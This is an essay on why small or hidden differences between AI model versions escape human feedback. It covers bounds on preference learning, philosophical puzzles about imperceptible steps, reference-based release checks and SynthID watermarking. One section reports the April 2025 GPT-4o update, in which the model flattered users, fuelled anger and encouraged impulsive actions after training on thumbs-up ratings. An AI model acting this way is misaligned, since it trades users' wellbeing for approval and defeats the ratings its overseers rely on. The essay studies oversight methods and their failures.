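Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, works out what happens when the feedback in the two worlds is almost the same. The worlds disagree only about a share α of prompts, the hard ones. On these, annotators lean one way or the other by a small amount ε, so that a label favours a given answer with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. On all other prompts, the labels are coin flips. Using the best policy for the wrong world costs γ, averaged over all prompts. After n prompts, every training method still has an expected loss in one of the worlds of at least

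(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε². The next table shows this minimum loss when 1% of prompts are hard.

| Majority share on hard prompts | After 1,000 prompts | After 10,000 prompts | After 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20γ | 0.03γ | almost 0 |
| 50.5% | 0.25γ | 0.25γ | 0.20γ |
| 50% | 0.25γ | 0.25γ | 0.25γ |

If the lean is ten times weaker, the developer needs about 100 times as many prompts. With no lean, adding prompts never lowers the minimum. The coin-toss argument gives γ/2 for that case, so Gaikwad's formula understates the loss.

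Gaikwad also shows how a developer could benefit from software that flags the hard prompts, by collecting labels only on those and following the majority. If 1% of prompts are hard and the majority is 55%, about 460 labels would reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ, although finding that many hard prompts would mean searching about 46,000 prompts.

This second result depends on which answer the annotators tend to favour. Under Gaikwad's rule, labels favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. If paracetamol is better in world 1, it gets 55% of the labels there. In world 2 ibuprofen is better and gets 45%, so paracetamol gets 55% again. The two worlds produce identical labels, so flagging the hard prompts doesn't help to distinguish them. The lower limit on the loss still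 holds, but the 460 labels are enough only if annotators favour the better answer in both worlds, in which case the theorem covers faint signals but not misleading ones.

To find out which way annotators lean, the developer needs judgments from another source. Gaikwad suggests estimating the bias from comparisons that someone has settled independently. A pharmacist could settle the comparisons between drug answers.

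The assumption about the other prompts is also strong. If their labels are coin flips, a model can't learn anything from them that helps with the hard ones. But the theorem limits only what a developer can learn from the feedback. The developer or the model can still know things from other sources. For example, a real language model may already have read that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

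### A limit that ignores the number of labels

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, considers more than two worlds. A person has one of M equally likely targets, each of which calls for a different action. The person forms a judgment about the target and then expresses it as feedback, and information can be lost at both stages. If the feedback carries at most C bits of information about the target, then in the simplest version the probability of choosing the wrong action is at least

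1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and one bit of feedback, the developer's minimum probability of error is 80%. The formula is not useful for two targets, because it gives a minimum of zero even when the feedback carries no information and the developer can only guess.

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't reduce the error below this floor. This holds only because each label in Cao's model concerns a new target. If a developer asks about the same target n times, the labels together can carry up to nC bits. The floor for 1,024 targets then falls to zero after nine one-bit labels. If each label carries only about 0.007 bits, as one vote in a 55–45 split does, the floor falls to zero after about 1,250 labels. The true error may still be well above zero at that point, but the formula no longer rules out a perfect method.

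Cao's limit therefore fits wants that change with every request, such as what one user needs on one occasion. A developer's standard for safe drug advice stays the same, so evidence about it can accumulate. But if each label carries no information, nC is zero however large n is, as in the two-worlds argument. Cao recommends making feedback more informative, which a developer could do by asking annotators for reasons as well as votes.

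### Small losses that add up

Both theorems are about training a model once, but developers update their models repeatedly. If a judge compares each version only with the one before it, each update can cause an unnoticed loss of up to δ. These losses can add up, as they did with the sleep advice and with sorting, so n updates can lower quality by up to nδ.

If unnoticed changes are as likely to improve a model as to harm it, they partly cancel. After 100 updates of size δ in random directions, the typical net change is about 10δ, compared with 100δ in the worst case, where every update does harm. A steady decline requires a consistent bias, such as one created by a rule for settling ties. A developer who always picks the cheaper of two apparently equal versions may introduce such a bias.

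### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone who knows where a series of steps leads and still seems to have a reason to take each one. In the essay's 1994 reprint, the person wears a device that applies an electric current to the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the person can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week the person may try any settings, then either stay at the current one or advance by one and receive $10,000. Each advance is permanent. Every step seems worth taking, but the highest settings are so painful that the person would give up all the money to return to 0.

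The self-torturer can compare the current setting with 0 every week, unlike a developer who compares only neighbouring versions, so information alone doesn't solve the puzzle.

One reply is arithmetical. If 1,000 steps together do more harm than $10 million can make up for, the average step does more harm than $10,000 can make up for. At least one step must then be a bad bargain, even if nobody can feel the harm it does. This assumes that the total harm can be divided among the steps and that each additional $10,000 makes up for as much harm as the last.

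Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn made a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain this argument with an example. Suppose the person tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. They might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of trials and the next one up "slightly painful" on 96%, and describe both as "moderately painful" the rest of the time. Since the two ends of the dial feel different, such frequencies must change somewhere between them. A person who cares about pain should treat the change as evidence that the higher setting hurts more.

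Because the psychometric function is gradual, detecting small differences takes many trials. Detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points with 80% power would take about 64,500 trials at each setting. Comparing settings 100 steps apart and estimating the average change per step would take far fewer.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how the current setting feels now, and descriptions from other occasions don't create a felt difference now. They also describe smokers for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. These smokers have no hidden tipping point, yet they may prefer to smoke each cigarette and still think that a lifetime of smoking isn't worth getting cancer. Tenenbaum and Raffman propose applying means–end reasoning to "vague projects", which have no definite point of completion. Elson, in *Tenenbaum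 and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the puzzle gives no reason to revise rational choice theory if it is only a case of the sorites paradox.

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But one more step will look just as attractive at that point as it did before, so White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Developers have an easier problem than the self-torturer because they can write down a limit before the first update, have someone else enforce it, and return to an earlier version if they go too far.

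### The money pump

The self-torturer ends up far from the starting point, whereas the person in the money-pump argument pays for a series of trades that lead back to it. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences follow Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, with taste first and sugar intake second. The drinker starts with one lump, swaps it for three, swaps three for two, and then pays a little to swap two for one, ending up with the original cup and less money.

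Someone who knew about all three offers could avoid this by stopping at three lumps, because they would foresee that taking two leads to paying for one. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies with a different set of offers. The seller first asks for a small fee to let the drinker keep one lump and end the trading. If the drinker refuses, the seller offers two lumps, and after another refusal, three. At the last stage the drinker would take three lumps over one, so the second stage is a choice between two and three, and the drinker would take two. The first choice is therefore between paying the fee to keep one lump and ending up with two. The drinker prefers one lump even with the fee and pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the same cup for free.

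Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump argument doesn't cover intransitive indifference. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, there is no cycle of strict preferences. A seller can move someone from A down to C only if that person agrees to swaps that make no visible difference.

An extension that Gustafsson published in 2010 tries to close this gap with three bets. They pay out A, B and C in a different order across three possible events:

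| Bet | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Bet 2 ties with bet 1 on the first two events and visibly beats it on the third. In the same way, bet 3 beats bet 2 and bet 1 beats bet 3, so the preferences form a strict cycle. Mongin objects that preferences may depend on the event. A rock climber might find three mountains equally dull when very fit and equally horrendous when unfit, and see a difference between the highest and lowest only when moderately fit. If the events are these levels of fitness, there is only one visible difference and no cycle.

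A judge with a discrimination threshold risks being exploited if they accept swaps between tied items or use another quality to break ties. The threshold alone doesn't always make them exploitable.

### Comparing every version with a fixed reference

A developer can limit the drift by keeping one version as a reference and rejecting any update that is visibly worse than it. If the judge rates quality on a single scale with a sharp threshold δ, no approved version is more than δ below the reference, however many updates there have been. For example, if each update lowers quality by 0.6δ, the second is 1.2δ below the reference and the judge rejects it.

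The reference becomes less useful as the model improves. A model that has gained 5δ could lose almost 6δ before it looked worse than the reference. One solution is to replace the reference whenever a new version visibly beats it. The reference's quality then never falls, and no approved version is more than δ below it.

But a moving reference can fail when judges care about more than one quality. If they use style to settle ties in accuracy, every update can beat the current reference while accuracy keeps falling, as in the earlier example of revisions that each lost 0.6 thresholds. It is therefore worth keeping the original reference alongside the moving one, because comparisons with the original would reveal the problem at the second update, when the total loss of accuracy reaches 1.2 thresholds.

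Neither reference reliably reveals a hidden difference such as the drug interaction. A fixed set of test prompts also misses changes that affect only prompts outside the set or appear only in long conversations.

### One extra error in a million

In 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each received two answers a week, ChatGPT would give a billion answers a week. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that lead to a harmful decision from 10 in a million to 11 in a million. An annotator would have to read about a million answers to see one extra case, but users would make 1,000 more harmful decisions every week.

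The same scale makes the difference measurable. If the developer assigned users to the two versions at random, about 165 million answers from each would be enough to detect it with 80% power. That is about a third of a week's traffic. But the developer would also need a record of the harmful decisions, which a thumbs-down button doesn't provide.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed acts that have imperceptible effects on many people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains that such acts are a problem for people who judge acts by their consequences, because an effect that nobody perceives doesn't seem to make an act wrong. She argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles these cases better than Parfit's account.

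Risk assessment suits the example above, where the harm to each affected person may be obvious and only its probability is small. An update that makes a billion answers very slightly duller is harder to assess. Adding up those losses requires an assumption like Edgeworth's about how small differences in pleasure combine, and some people would say there are no losses to add.

### The GPT-4o update

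On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

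OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the release the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from its monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

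This case resembles the accumulation of small steps, except that the steps all came in one release. But some judges could detect the combined change, since some experts noticed something and the problem was clear after two days of wider use. Bias was also a more basic weakness of the A/B tests than low sensitivity. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a larger test might only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

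The experts' reaction is evidence that experienced testers can notice what user ratings miss, but it is hard to say how reliable they are, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and in some cases to try new versions with volunteers first.

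### A watermark that users didn't notice

In the opposite case, software can find a difference that users' ratings don't reveal. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a method Google uses to mark text from its Gemini models.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. The watermarking method SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give every candidate token a series of random-looking scores, each 0 or 1. It draws many candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. The first score decides the first round, the second score the second round, and so on, usually for 30 rounds. The winner becomes the next token. Averaged over the random scores, each token's probability is the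 same as without the watermark.

Software with the key can recalculate the scores. They average about 0.5 in ordinary text and slightly more in watermarked text. A passage of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores, so if they behave like independent coin flips, ordinary text will average more than 0.515 only about 1% of the time. The detector combines thousands of weak clues, as a developer does when pooling votes. It works better on longer passages and less well when the model has little choice of words.

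Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by sending a random share of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked version. Across about 20 million watermarked and ordinary responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test, raters compared a smaller model's watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

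These tests measured quality, not whether people could recognise the watermark. The Gemini users rated single responses, and nobody asked them to look for a difference. But the results show that two sets of outputs can get practically equal ratings from users and still differ in a way that an instrument can detect. This watermark seems harmless, and its designers meant it to leave quality unchanged, but equal ratings alone couldn't have shown that the texts contained no hidden pattern.

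### Finer oversight

Pooled statistics are the easiest way to look for small differences, because developers already collect ratings. The Gemini test shows how closely pooled statistics can compare two versions on average. They are much less reliable when raters share a bias, as the GPT-4o update shows.

Instruments can be far more sensitive than people, but someone has to know what to measure. The watermark detector needs the key, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process only after the problem had appeared. For differences nobody has defined yet, Gaikwad suggests training two preference models on different views of the data and flagging the prompts on which they disagree. This could find some hard prompts, but if both models learned from annotators who didn't know about the drug interaction, they might well agree about ibuprofen, and that prompt wouldn't be flagged.

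Checking parts of an answer separately can reveal a hidden difference, as it might with the warfarin answers, but it is less suitable for small differences that add up. If an answer has ten parts and each is 0.6δ worse than before, every part may pass even though the whole answer is 6δ worse. Developers should also compare the complete outputs, as OpenAI's experience with changes that looked beneficial separately suggests.

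Outcome data can settle the two-worlds problem directly. If ibuprofen causes more bleeding in people who take warfarin, a comparison of patients can show this even when annotators' votes can't. Early use of the GPT-4o update also revealed what earlier tests had missed. But people may be harmed before the developer has an answer. Some outcomes take years to appear, and their causes can be hard to identify without random assignment. A developer also can't ethically give patients advice it suspects is dangerous just to measure the result. In medicine, though, other people have often already collected the data, and a pharmacist who knows the research can apply it to a new answer.

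### Are most undetectable differences harmless?

A reasonable objection to this effort is that many undetectable differences don't matter. Nobody is likely to be worse off because an answer says "no coffee late in the day" instead of "no coffee after lunch", or because a watermark changed a few words. If no person or instrument could ever find that a difference affects anyone, a developer who judges outputs by their effects has no reason to prefer one output to the other.

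This is probably true of most near-ties, taken one at a time. But, as the warfarin answers show, a near-even vote does not prove that a difference is harmless. It is more useful to ask how much harm a wrong choice could do and how often the developer will repeat it. Choosing the slightly worse poem once does very little harm. A slight preference for agreeable answers can matter more if training reinforces it across millions of conversations. A single mistake in drug advice may be serious, so it makes sense to pay for an expert check even when annotators see no difference.
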